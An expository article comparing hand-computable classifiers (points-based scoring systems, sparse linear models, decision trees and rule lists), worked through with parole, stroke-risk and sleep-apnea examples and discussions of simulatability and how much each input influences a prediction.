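# What a person can compute by hand with scoring systems, sparse linear models, decision trees and rule lists

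## Four kinds of model that can be worked on paper

A classifier uses facts about a case to assign it to one of a few classes. For example, it might use a patient's age and medical history to predict whether they will have a stroke, or a prisoner's record to predict whether they will break parole. Most modern classifiers run on a computer and involve far more arithmetic than anyone could follow, but some are small enough to work through with a pencil. These mostly take one of four forms: scoring systems, sparse linear models, decision trees and rule lists.

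Suppose a library wants to predict which loans will come back late. The facts it has about each loan are the inputs, or features. A binary input has only two possible values, such as yes and no, or 1 and 0. One example is whether the borrower has returned a book late before. The number of books the borrower has out can be made binary by asking whether it is more than five, where five is the threshold. A classifier can also compare a total with a threshold at the end of a calculation, predicting one class above it and another below. Some classifiers instead give a predicted probability, such as a 30% chance that the loan will be late.

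### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear classifier with few terms and small whole-number coefficients, the points. For the library it might be:

A loan gets 2 points if the borrower has returned a book late before, 1 point if the borrower has more than five books out, and 1 point if the loan is for over a month. The scoring system predicts "late" if the total is 2 or more.

The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates scoring systems with a five-row score for sleep apnea and traces their history back at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for estimating whether a prisoner would break parole. He used the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions and sorted them on 21 factors, including offence, family conditions and work record.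 Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how the points were assigned. Of all the men paroled from Joliet prison, 28.4% had violated parole. A man earned one point if the rate for his group was below this average, as it was for men with a record of regular work (12.2%) or irregular work (24.3%). Men with only casual work (30.3%) or no work record (44.4%) earned nothing. Adding up the points for every factor gave each man a total between 0 and 21, and a table converted the total into a violation rate. The rate was 1.5% for Joliet men with 16 points or more and 76% for those with two to four.

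Vold objected that Burgess gave every factor the same weight, although some plainly mattered more than others. Vold also objected that the subclasses of the "social type" factor, such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and drunkard, overlapped. One man could easily be all of these at once, so a second person sorting the same thousand files would probably have sorted them differently. Deciding which men should get the ones was harder than adding up 21 of them, and a simple form doesn't help with that decision.

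Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reports that Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores and found that they put the parole cases in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). A later analysis found that 12 items predicted as well as the original 21, and the Illinois State Prison moved to the shorter table. Such tables had been in official use in Illinois since 1933, according to Burgess (1936) in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*. He warns that a statement of a man's chances fails in its purpose if a parole board uses it "too mechanically".

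Medicine has many such scores. One of the best known, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *FasterRisk* that the name describes nearly the whole model. Heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes add one point each, and a past stroke adds two. CHADS2 and Burgess's table are both risk scores, meaning scoring systems with a table that converts the total into a probability. In one example from *FasterRisk*, a score for breast lesions, a total of 0 means a 35.2% risk of malignancy and a total of 4 means a 64.8% risk. Other scoring systems, like the one in the library example, have only a cut-off.

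### Sparse linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

It is sparse when most of the weights are zero, so that most inputs drop out. The weights that remain are real numbers, not small whole ones:

> Score = 1.37 × (late before) + 0.08 × (number of books out) − 1.60
>
> Predict "late" if the score is above 0.

A borrower with one past late return and four books out scores 1.37 + 0.32 − 1.60 = 0.09, which is just enough for a prediction of "late".

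The usual way to fit a sparse linear model is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Ordinary fitting chooses the weights that minimise the error on past cases. The lasso minimises that error plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|). As the constant λ grows, more weights become exactly zero.

A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small integers. Many medical scores were made by roughly the method of fitting a lasso and rounding its weights, but rounding can distort the model. In an example from Liu and colleagues, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half of the inputs and makes the largest weight equal to the third largest.

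### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests, each of which checks a single input. A person starts at the top, or root, follows the branch that fits the case at each test, and stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction.

A decision tree can predict whether a borrower will return books late. The first split is on whether the borrower has been late before. If so, the prediction is "late" for a borrower with more than five books out and "on time" otherwise. If not, the prediction is "late" for a loan of over a month and "on time" otherwise.

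This tree has four leaves and a depth of two, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path. Rudin and colleagues credit James Morgan and John Sonquist with the first algorithm for building trees from data, in 1963. The best-known algorithm is CART, short for *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Leo Breiman and others. CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the test that best separates the cases at the root, does the same within each branch, and never goes back to repair a poor early choice. It then prunes branches that contribute little. Rudin and colleagues argue that because greedy trees don't revisit early choices, they tend to be less accurate and less interpretable than they could be.

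### Rule lists and decision sets

A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The prediction comes only from the first rule that applies.

> If the borrower works at the library, then "on time".
>
> Otherwise, if late before, then "late"; otherwise "on time".

The order of the rules matters, because a librarian with a past late return gets "on time" from this list but would get "late" if the two rules changed places. The form comes from *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987), which defines it as a list of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a condition made of one or more yes/no tests joined by "and", each v is 0 or 1, and the last condition is always true. A case gets the v paired with the first f it satisfies. Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, which come first. He was studying what a computer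 can learn efficiently from examples, but the format has also proved popular for models that people read. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a seven-line list, built from the records of 12,586 patients, that addresses the same problem as CHADS2. Its first line gives patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) a 58.9% risk of stroke within a year, and its last line gives patients who match no earlier line a risk of 8.7%.

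If the rules have no order, they form a decision set, and several may apply to the same case. In the version that Rudin and colleagues describe, every rule predicts the same class, and a case belongs to that class if it satisfies at least one rule.

Trees, lists and sets can be converted into one another. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and any tree can be written as a list by making the path to each leaf a rule. The library tree becomes this list: if late before and more than five books out, "late"; otherwise, if late before, "on time"; otherwise, if the loan is over a month, "late"; otherwise, "on time". The predictions are identical, but the list takes longer to read because "late before" now appears twice.

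No similar relation holds between trees and points. No assignment of points to those three yes/no inputs can reproduce the library tree. The tree predicts "late" for a borrower whose only yeses are "late before" and "more than five books", and for one whose only yes is "over a month". It predicts "on time" for a borrower whose only yeses are "late before" and "over a month", and for one whose only yes is "more than five books". Each pair of borrowers has, between them, exactly one yes on every input, so the two pairs have the same combined total whatever the points are. The first two borrowers therefore cannot both reach the threshold while the other two both fall short. In the tree, the effect of a long loan depends on the borrower's history. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a plain sum of points cannot represent it.

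### Simulatability

When they are small, all of these models are simulatable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), which tested the idea on 1,000 people, defines simulatability as a person's ability to run a model without a computer and get the correct output. Simulatability in this sense comes in degrees, and one can measure it by having people try to run a model.

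Lipton distinguished two versions of the idea, one about the total size of the model and the other about the work that a single prediction takes. Decision trees show the difference best. A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, yet no case passes through more than ten tests. The work can also vary from case to case within one tree. Slack and colleagues show a tree in which one input reaches its answer at depth five, after 17 elementary operations by their count, and another at depth ten, after 32. In a rule list, a case that meets the first condition is finished at once, while a case that reaches the default must first fail every rule. In a linear model, every non-zero weight is part of the sum for every case, so the work grows with the size of the model.

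Murdoch and colleagues set a stricter test than work per prediction. They require that a person be able to simulate the model internally and reason about its entire decision-making process for an arbitrary input. The tree with 1,024 leaves surely fails this test, even though a person can trace any one case down it. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only when the inputs are few and the underlying relationship is simple. They name trees and rule lists as the standard examples.

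Lipton is warier of calling any form of model interpretable, because a model of any type can grow too large for a person to work through in a "reasonable" time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so none of these three forms is interpretable in itself. The argument seems right, and it means that calling trees interpretable tells a reader little without the size of the tree. The usual measures of size are the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a tree and rules in a list. These units differ, so sizes are awkward to compare across the forms.

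### Getting the prediction and gauging the inputs

A person can work out a model's prediction without seeing how much each input matters. A librarian who follows the tree for a borrower with a late return and two books out reaches "on time" after two tests but learns nothing about the effect of a long loan. The points table shows the weight of every input, even to someone who doesn't do the sum. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Decomposability is closer than simulatability to seeing how much each input matters.

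An input's influence is how much the model's score or decision changes when the input changes. A change can affect the score but not the decision. On the library's points, a borrower with a late return, seven books out and a short loan has a total of 3. Returning two of the books lowers the total to 2, but the prediction is still "late". Influence in this sense describes the model rather than the world. As Lipton observes, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age.

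Researchers test the two abilities with different tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets a model and an input and states what the model will predict. In counterfactual simulation, the person has to find a change to the input that would change the prediction, such as a change that would make the model classify a loan as "on time". In a "what if" question, a related and usually easier task, the person gets the change and only has to state the new prediction.

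Models that can be worked on paper have practical advantages. Rudin and colleagues note that practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice often need to memorise a model, and a score that fits on an index card can be used without a computer. Short models are also easier to check. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can require over 130 inputs, and typing errors in these inputs have affected its results. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence attorney whose client has received a high risk score from a machine-learned model. The attorney may want to recompute the score to check it, which is forward simulation, and then argue about how much a small change in the facts about the client would have changed the score.

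## Steps from input to prediction in each form

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, give a five-row score for deciding which patients probably have obstructive sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They built it with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, whose doctors wanted a model with at most five inputs. A computer searched for the best whole-number points between −10 and 10. The rows use age, sex, hypertension (high blood pressure) and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres).

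| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| BMI of at least 30 | 2 |
| BMI of at least 40 | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

The score predicts apnea if the total is greater than 1. A man of 52 with normal blood pressure and a BMI of 33 meets only the condition in the third row, so he has 2 points and the score predicts apnea. A woman of 48 with hypertension and a BMI of 34 has 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 points, so it predicts no apnea.

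The two BMI rows overlap. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), which uses a language model to write clinical decision rules, describes additive scores in which every satisfied condition adds its weight, whether or not the conditions overlap. A patient with a BMI of 42 therefore gets 4 points for BMI, 2 from each row. Someone who read the rows as alternative bands would give only 2. For a woman with a BMI of 40 or more and just one of the two four-point conditions, they would get a total of 0 (4 + 2 − 6) instead of 2 (4 + 4 − 6), and so the wrong prediction.

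### The 24 profiles

Two sexes, two age groups, hypertension or none, and three bands of BMI make 24 possible profiles. These are their totals:

| | Men, BMI under 30 | Men, 30 to under 40 | Men, 40 or over | Women, BMI under 30 | Women, 30 to under 40 | Women, 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, no hypertension | 0 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Under 60, hypertension | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
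| 60 or over, no hypertension | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 or over, hypertension | 8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A total of 2 or more predicts apnea, as happens for 11 of the 12 male profiles and 5 of the 12 female ones. A man reaches 2 if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a BMI of at least 30. A woman reaches it if she meets at least two of three conditions: age 60 or over, hypertension, and a BMI of at least 40.

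Ustun and Rudin report that the small numbers helped the doctors put the score into words. The verbal version is correct for men. For women, it requires a BMI of at least 40 together with either age or hypertension, so it misses women who qualify by age and hypertension alone. For example, a 67-year-old woman with hypertension and a BMI of 27 has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the score predicts apnea, but the verbal rule does not. The same is true if her BMI is 35, which raises her total to 4.

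The paper also gives the score as a formula, with a constant of −1 and a comparison with zero. The formula agrees with the score sheet (4 + 4 − 6 − 1 = 1, which is positive), so a misprint in the sheet doesn't explain the discrepancy. The verbal rule is wrong for 2 of the 24 profiles. This is one error in one paper, but the people who made it knew the score well, and the sums are easy. Getting the right total for one patient is evidently easier than stating what the score does for all patients, and the harder task is closer to the stricter test of simulatability that Murdoch and colleagues set.

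### The same score as a tree and as a list

A tree that asks about sex, age, hypertension and BMI, in that order, makes exactly the same predictions:

- Man
  - 60 or over: apnea
  - Under 60
    - Hypertension: apnea
    - No hypertension: apnea if BMI is at least 30, otherwise no apnea
- Woman
  - 60 or over
    - Hypertension: apnea
    - No hypertension: apnea if BMI is at least 40, otherwise no apnea
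  - Under 60
    - Hypertension: apnea if BMI is at least 40, otherwise no apnea
    - No hypertension: no apnea

The tree has ten leaves. A man of 60 or over reaches a leaf after two tests, and no patient needs more than four. The mean over the 24 profiles is 3.1 tests (75 in total). The mean for actual patients depends on who comes to the clinic, and would be closer to two if most were men of 60 or over.

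As a rule list, the score needs six rules and a default:

1. If male and 60 or over, then apnea.
2. Otherwise, if male with hypertension, then apnea.
3. Otherwise, if male with a BMI of at least 30, then apnea.
4. Otherwise, if 60 or over with hypertension, then apnea.
5. Otherwise, if 60 or over with a BMI of at least 40, then apnea.
6. Otherwise, if hypertension and a BMI of at least 40, then apnea.
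7. Otherwise, no apnea.

The list also agrees with the table on every profile. Since all six rules predict apnea, their order doesn't matter, so the list works equally well as a decision set.

The table below shows how many checks each version takes. A check means reading one condition and deciding whether the patient meets it. Someone who follows the rule list exactly as written checks "male" separately in each of the first three rules.

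| Version | Checks per patient | Mean checks over the 24 profiles | Additions | Comparisons of a total with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all rows | 5 | 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Score, stopping early | 2 to 4 | 3.1 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Tree | 2 to 4 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule list | 2 to 9 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row of the table describes a scorer who starts with sex and stops as soon as the remaining points cannot change the result. All the points after the sex row are positive, so a total that has reached 2 cannot fall below it, and the scorer can stop after two checks for a man of 60 or over. A woman under 60 without hypertension has −6 after three checks. The BMI rows can add at most 4, so the scorer can stop there too. A woman at −2 can reach 2 only with a BMI of at least 40, and a man at 0 needs a BMI of at least 30, so one check of BMI is enough for either of them.

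For each profile, this scorer looks up the same facts as the tree, because the tree records where a scorer who takes the rows in that order could stop. The tree's stopping points are worked out in advance, whereas the scorer must keep a running total and compare it with the points still to come. But the scorer can take the rows in any order. If men's BMI comes before their age and hypertension, the mean over the 24 profiles falls to 3.0. If nobody has weighed the patient yet, the other rows may settle the prediction anyway. A tree can have a different order in each branch, but whoever draws it has to choose the orders beforehand.

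The rule list requires the same facts as the tree, but more reading. For a man under 60 with no hypertension and a BMI under 30, the reader makes nine checks to find that six rules don't apply, though only four facts about him matter. A reader who remembers the answers can skip most of the repeated checks.

With more rows, a tree can become far too big to print. Burgess's parole table had 21 factors worth one point each. Suppose that a parole board had released every man with at least 11 points. Scoring a man would take at most 21 checks. Following an equivalent tree would also take at most 21, but the tree would have 705,432 leaves, because it needs separate branches for many combinations that the score treats alike by adding up points. Reordering the questions would not make it smaller. A tree for "at least k of n conditions" has as many leaves as there are ways to choose k things from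 n + 1. For the apnea score, this gives four leaves for men, who need one condition of three, and six for women, who need two of three.

People don't always follow a form's steps. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 24 undergraduates think aloud as they predicted an AI system's outputs with the help of linear weights or a decision tree. With the tree, the students went from an attribute to its threshold and on to the next attribute, largely as the form prescribes. With the weights, some approximated the sum, while others judged from the contributions of individual attributes. Step counts therefore describe the procedure, and experiments are needed to determine whether fewer steps also lead to fewer mistakes.

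### Two linear formulas worked by hand

For comparison, Ustun and Rudin fitted other models to the same patients. The lasso gave this formula, which predicts apnea when the result is above zero:

> 0.13 × snoring + 0.12 × hypertension − 0.26 × female − 0.17

With three yes/no inputs, there are only eight cases. A man who snores and has hypertension gets 0.13 + 0.12 − 0.17 = 0.08, and the prediction is apnea. With snoring alone he gets −0.04, with hypertension alone −0.05, and with neither −0.17. A woman with both gets −0.18, so the formula never predicts apnea for a woman. The formula therefore predicts apnea exactly when the patient is male, snores and has hypertension, so a person can check these three conditions instead of adding two-decimal numbers.

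Ustun and Rudin also used the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that adds a second penalty, on the squares of the weights. Its formula has the same inputs:

> 0.03 × snoring + 0.02 × hypertension − 0.09 × female − 0.02

Again, no woman can score above zero. A man who snores scores 0.01, or 0.03 if he also has hypertension, so the model predicts apnea in both cases. A man who has hypertension but doesn't snore scores 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. Because the printed weights are rounded to two decimals, his true score could be above or below zero. A reader therefore can't tell whether the rule is "male and snores" or "male, and snores or has hypertension". The lasso formula doesn't have this problem, because its closest case is 0.04 from zero, too far for rounding to have changed the prediction.

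If a model has real-valued weights, a person who works from the printed formula may be using a slightly different model from the one on the computer. A scoring system avoids this problem because its printed points are exactly the ones the model uses.

### Why whole numbers are enough for yes/no inputs

The lasso formula also has an exact version in points: 1 for snoring, 1 for hypertension, −1 for female, and a prediction of apnea at 2 or more. Every linear threshold on yes/no inputs can be written exactly in whole-number points. With p inputs there are only 2ᵖ possible cases, so there is always a gap between the highest total that means "no" and the lowest that means "yes". The cut-off can move within that gap, and the weights can all shift slightly, without changing any prediction. One can therefore replace the weights and the cut-off with nearby fractions, then multiply them all by a common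 denominator to get whole numbers.

Different points can give the same predictions. Halving the points in the apnea score gives 2, 2, 1, 1 and −3, and predicting apnea at a total of 1 or more leaves all 24 predictions unchanged. Ustun and Rudin's method searches for the smallest whole-number points that give the same predictions. It didn't find these because it adds a whole-number constant to the total, compares the result with zero, and counts a result of exactly zero as a mistake. Under that convention, the constant must be −1 or lower, and the published points are the smallest that make these predictions.

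How large the whole numbers must be depends on how close the cases come to the boundary. Ustun and Rudin prove that whole numbers between −Λ and Λ can do at least as well on the training cases as a given set of P real weights if

Λ > X√P / (2γ)

Here X is the length of the longest case, where a case's length is the square root of the sum of its squared inputs. The margin γ is the smallest distance from any case to the boundary, where the distance is the absolute value of the case's weighted sum divided by the length of the list of weights. In the proof, the weights are scaled to length Λ and each one is rounded to the nearest whole number. Rounding changes each weight by at most a half, so it changes a case's total by at most X√P/2. If this is less than Λγ, no total can cross zero.

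For the lasso formula, the constant counts as a fourth input that is always 1. The longest case has four ones, so its length X is 2, and √P is also 2. The weights have length 0.357 and the closest case is 0.04 from zero, so γ is about 0.11. The condition is then Λ > 17.9, so whole numbers up to 18 are certain to be enough. The theorem's bound can be much larger than necessary, and here weights of 2, 2 and −2 with a constant of −3 are enough. Ustun and Rudin add that smaller numbers suffice if one accepts a few extra mistakes, since the closest cases then no longer count towards γ.

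Some rules need large points. One example is a rule list with single conditions and alternating answers: if A, yes; otherwise, if B, no; otherwise, if C, yes; otherwise, if D, no; otherwise, if E, yes; otherwise, no. To reproduce this list with points, A has to outweigh B and D together, and B has to cancel C and E together. The smallest whole numbers that work are 5, −3, 2, −1 and 1, with a cut-off at 1. Each rule added at the top needs a weight equal to the sum of the next two, ignoring signs, so a list of ten rules needs a top weight of 55 and a list of twenty needs 6,765. A person can follow the twenty-rule list without arithmetic, and will often finish after one or two rules.

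Thus a sum can be much shorter than a tree, and a list can be much easier to work out than a sum. Some trees, such as the library tree with its interaction between late returns and long loans, can't be reproduced by points on the original inputs alone. *Probabilistic scoring lists for interpretable machine learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a row for a combination of inputs can fix this. The library could give 1 point for a long loan, 1 point for a past late return together with more than five books, and −1 for a past late return together with a long loan. With a cut-off at 1, this score matches the tree exactly, but the person now has to check pairs of conditions, as in a rule list.

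### Continuous inputs

The argument for whole-number weights requires a finite number of cases, but an input such as BMI can take any value in a range. If a formula adds weighted age to weighted BMI, its boundary is a sloping line, and any change in the ratio of the two weights changes the prediction for some possible patient. Whole-number weights can approximate the line as closely as one likes, but a closer approximation may need larger numbers, which the person has to multiply by the patient's age and BMI. Ustun and Rudin's theorem still applies to the training cases, which are finite in number, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole-number weights will give the same predictions as the original weights for new cases.

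Most scoring systems avoid multiplication by cutting the input into yes/no conditions. Hanselle and colleagues note that this always loses information. For a man under 60 without hypertension, the apnea score predicts "no apnea" at a BMI of 29.9 and "apnea" at 30, but his total doesn't change between 30 and 39.9. A tree cuts continuous inputs in the same way, so it can only approximate a sloping line with a series of steps. The position of the cuts is therefore part of the model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cuts and the points together.

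### Probabilities and risk tables

A yes/no prediction depends only on which side of the cut-off the total falls, so multiplying the points and the cut-off by ten changes nothing. A probability does depend on the scale. The usual way to turn a linear total s, with its constant included, into a probability is the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. Few people can work out powers of e on paper, and a real-valued formula with five yes/no inputs may have 32 different totals. With small whole-number points, many cases share a total, and a short printed table can replace the function. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce the table for the stroke score CHADS2, in which the 32 combinations of inputs have only seven totals:

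| Total | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

The person adds up the points and reads the risk from a table. Each point raises the risk by nearly half. The printed risks can also include a change of scale that the person doesn't have to calculate. Liu and colleagues divide the total by a multiplier before applying the logistic function, which lets them keep the points between −5 and 5. In their score for breast lesions, the printed risks for totals of 0 and 4 (35.2% and 64.8%) imply a multiplier of about 3.3. Without it, the risks for those totals would be 12% and 88%. The multiplier changes only the printed risks, so the person does the same addition either way.

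The apnea score has no risk table, and its totals should not be read as probabilities. Ustun and Rudin explain in their work on risk scores that scores of this type perform well at the one cut-off they were made for. With a risk score, the user chooses the cut-off, for example acting on any risk of 60% or more, and can change it later.

A scorer also can't stop early if each total has its own risk. A man of 60 or over is certain to pass the apnea cut-off, but his total may be anything from 4 to 12, so the scorer would need every fact the score uses to find his risk. A tree that gave the risk for each total would need 24 leaves instead of ten. Trees and rule lists that give probabilities usually have far fewer probabilities than there are combinations of inputs, and they give everyone in a leaf or under a rule the same one.

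### Probabilistic scoring lists

Hanselle and colleagues' probabilistic scoring list combines points with early stopping. It has a fixed order of inputs, a whole number of points for each input, and a separate set of probabilities for each stage. The person checks one input, updates the total and looks up the probability for that total at the current stage. The person stops if the probability is high or low enough to act on, and otherwise checks the next input. Within a stage, a higher total never means a lower probability.

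Their example has four yes/no inputs. Each column gives the probability of the positive class once the person has checked that input, with the points for a yes in brackets:

| Running total | No input yet | First (1) | Second (−2) | Third (1) | Fourth (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | | 0.9 |
| 3 | | | | | 0.9 |
| 2 | | | | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
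| −1 | | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −2 | | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the answers to the first three inputs are yes, no and yes, the running total goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and then rises to 2. The probability starts at 0.3 and becomes 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.9. Someone who considers 0.9 high enough can stop there without asking about the fourth input.

Stopping early on the apnea score is safe because the remaining rows cannot change the prediction, but a person who stops here accepts that the fourth input might have changed the estimate. A yes would bring the total to 4 and leave the probability at 0.9, while a no would leave the total at 2, for which the last column gives only 0.7. That figure is lower partly because different cases can have the same total. At the last stage, a case with a yes on every input also has a total of 2 (1 − 2 + 1 + 2), so it gets the same 0.7.

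Pooling keeps the table small by reducing the 16 combinations of four yes/no inputs to seven entries in the last column. A tree could have a leaf for each combination, and Hanselle and colleagues consider one sequence of checks more interpretable than many possible paths. But a scoring list checks inputs in the same order for everyone, while a tree can check different inputs for different people.

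How sure a person must be before stopping depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one medical example, Hanselle and colleagues treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who accepts that ratio should rule out the illness only if its probability is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. No entry in the example table is that low, so this doctor could never rule out the illness with that list. The probabilities in the later columns are also less certain than they look, because each new input spreads the same patients over more totals. In data on 1,199 people with chest pain, no one had a total of 7 at the fourth stage, so the range of uncertainty for that total came entirely from neighbouring totals.

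Counting checks treats all inputs as equally easy to obtain. *Learning decision catalogues for situated decision making* (Heid, Hanselle and colleagues, 2024) separates the computation a model takes from how hard it is to comprehend and from the cost of its inputs. Taking a temperature, for example, is much cheaper than a blood test. When inputs are expensive, stopping one check sooner may matter more than avoiding an addition. Hanselle and colleagues compared scoring lists with decision trees on two medical datasets that record what each input costs. On liver data, with blood tests at about $5 to $10 each, the lists gave better probabilities than the trees after several tests. On a larger thyroid dataset, the two were about equal at first, but both got worse as inputs were added, the lists more than the trees.

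With more than two classes, the person has to keep several totals at once. Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2026), in *MSL*, give a list for guessing a football player's position from five facts, with separate points for forward, midfielder, defender and goalkeeper. For a tall player with long playing time, few shots, a low pass success rate and few aerial duels won, defender and goalkeeper each have 3 points after the first two inputs, shots and playing time. The next two inputs add nothing, and height then raises goalkeeper to 5 and lowers defender to 2. The person can easily pick the highest total by hand but can't easily turn the totals into probabilities, because each probability depends on all four totals and a table with one risk per total no longer suffices.

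## Seeing how much each input matters

Scoring systems allow quick predictions, and Ustun and Rudin argue that the few rows and small whole-number points also help users "gauge the influence of each input variable with respect to the others". They cite psychological findings that people can handle only about seven things at once and are bad at estimating how three or more variables are related. Yet the doctors' verbal summary of the apnea score is wrong for 2 of the 24 profiles. A reader can see from a score sheet how many points each condition adds, but how much the condition matters depends on what one measures.

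### Points and weights

In a linear model without combined inputs, a given change in an input has the same effect on everyone's score. Hypertension adds 4 points whether the patient is a thin woman of 30 or an obese man of 70. A reader can see this from one row of the sheet, without knowing anything else about the patient. This property, which trees and rule lists generally lack, is the best argument for Ustun and Rudin's claim.

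Comparing weights is harder, because they depend on the units of the inputs. The library formula multiplies a past late return by 1.37 and the number of books out by 0.08. The first weight is 17 times the second, but going from 2 books to 20 adds 1.44 to the score, which is more than a past late return adds. If the library counted books in dozens, the weight would be 0.96 and every prediction would stay the same. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, point out that a small weight can have a large influence if its input has large values. They had records on 33,796 released prisoners and turned all 48 inputs into yes/no conditions, partly to avoid this confusion.

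A yes/no input can change only from 0 to 1, so its points equal its full effect on the score. But some conditions are much rarer than others. Only 6% of the prisoners were women, while 38% were in their thirties when they left prison. If a score gave many points for being a woman, those points would greatly change each woman's total but account for little of the variation in totals across all the prisoners.

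Splitting a continuous input into several conditions also spreads its influence over several rows. On the apnea sheet, a patient whose BMI goes from 27 to 42 gains 4 points, as many as for hypertension, because a BMI of 42 meets both the "at least 30" and "at least 40" conditions. Each BMI row is worth only 2 points, so BMI looks half as important as hypertension when the rows are read separately. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) builds constraints of this kind into its analysis of rules. In its example, a person without a job cannot have a salary above 50,000, so changing only one of these inputs may describe someone who cannot exist.

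Correlated inputs cause a similar problem even when no combination is impossible. Suppose that, in a clinic's records, the patients with a BMI of at least 30 are exactly those with a waist of over a metre. A score with 2 points for BMI and none for waist gives every patient the same total as a score with 1 point for each, or with 5 for BMI and −3 for waist, so the records are not enough to determine how many points BMI should get. A method that looks for few terms will arbitrarily keep one of the two inputs and drop the other. If it drops waist, a reader of the finished sheet will see that waist has no influence on the score and may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with apnea.

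Something like this may have happened with the apnea data. The lasso formula uses snoring and ignores age, while the score gives 4 points for age and ignores snoring. Overlap between the inputs is probably not the whole explanation, because the two models don't predict equally well. Still, someone who wanted to know whether age matters would get opposite answers from two sparse models of the same patients.

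### Effects on the score and on the decision

One can measure an input's influence on the decision by comparing pairs of patients who differ only in that input and counting how often their predictions differ. The 24 apnea profiles form 12 such pairs each for sex, age and hypertension. For BMI, comparing the lowest band with the highest gives 8 pairs.

| Input | Change in score | Pairs | Pairs with different predictions |
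|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6 | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Age | 4 | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Hypertension | 4 | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| BMI, under 30 against 40 or over | 4 | 8 | 3 (38%) |

The counts for sex, age and hypertension match their points only by coincidence. If the score required a total of 4 instead of 2, sex would change the prediction in 8 pairs, while age and hypertension would still change it in 4 each. The points would not change, so a reader who looked only at them would miss the difference.

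These counts also treat every profile as equally common. Among patients aged 60 or over with hypertension, men and women all reach 2 points, so sex never changes the prediction, although it still changes the total by 6. In a clinic where most patients were in this group, sex would rarely change the prediction.

Stated without points, the score predicts apnea for anyone who meets at least two of four conditions (male, 60 or over, hypertension, BMI of at least 40) and for any man with a BMI of at least 30. Being male therefore counts exactly as much as being 60 or over, except when combined with a BMI between 30 and 40. The sheet gives 6 points for sex and 4 for age, and few readers would guess that this combination is the only difference between them.

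In a risk score, the same number of points can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the patient's other conditions. A past stroke adds 2 points to a CHADS2 total. This raises the risk from 1.9% to 4.0% for a patient with none of the other conditions, and from 8.5% to 18.2% for a patient with all of them. The risk roughly doubles both times, but the increase is 2.1 percentage points in the first case and 9.7 in the second.

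### Trees

A tree has no running total, so an input can matter only by sending a case to a different leaf. Whether it does depends on which branch the case follows. In the library tree, loan length decides the prediction for borrowers who have never been late and makes no difference for anyone else. To judge how much an input matters overall, a reader has to find every branch that tests it and work out which cases reach those branches.

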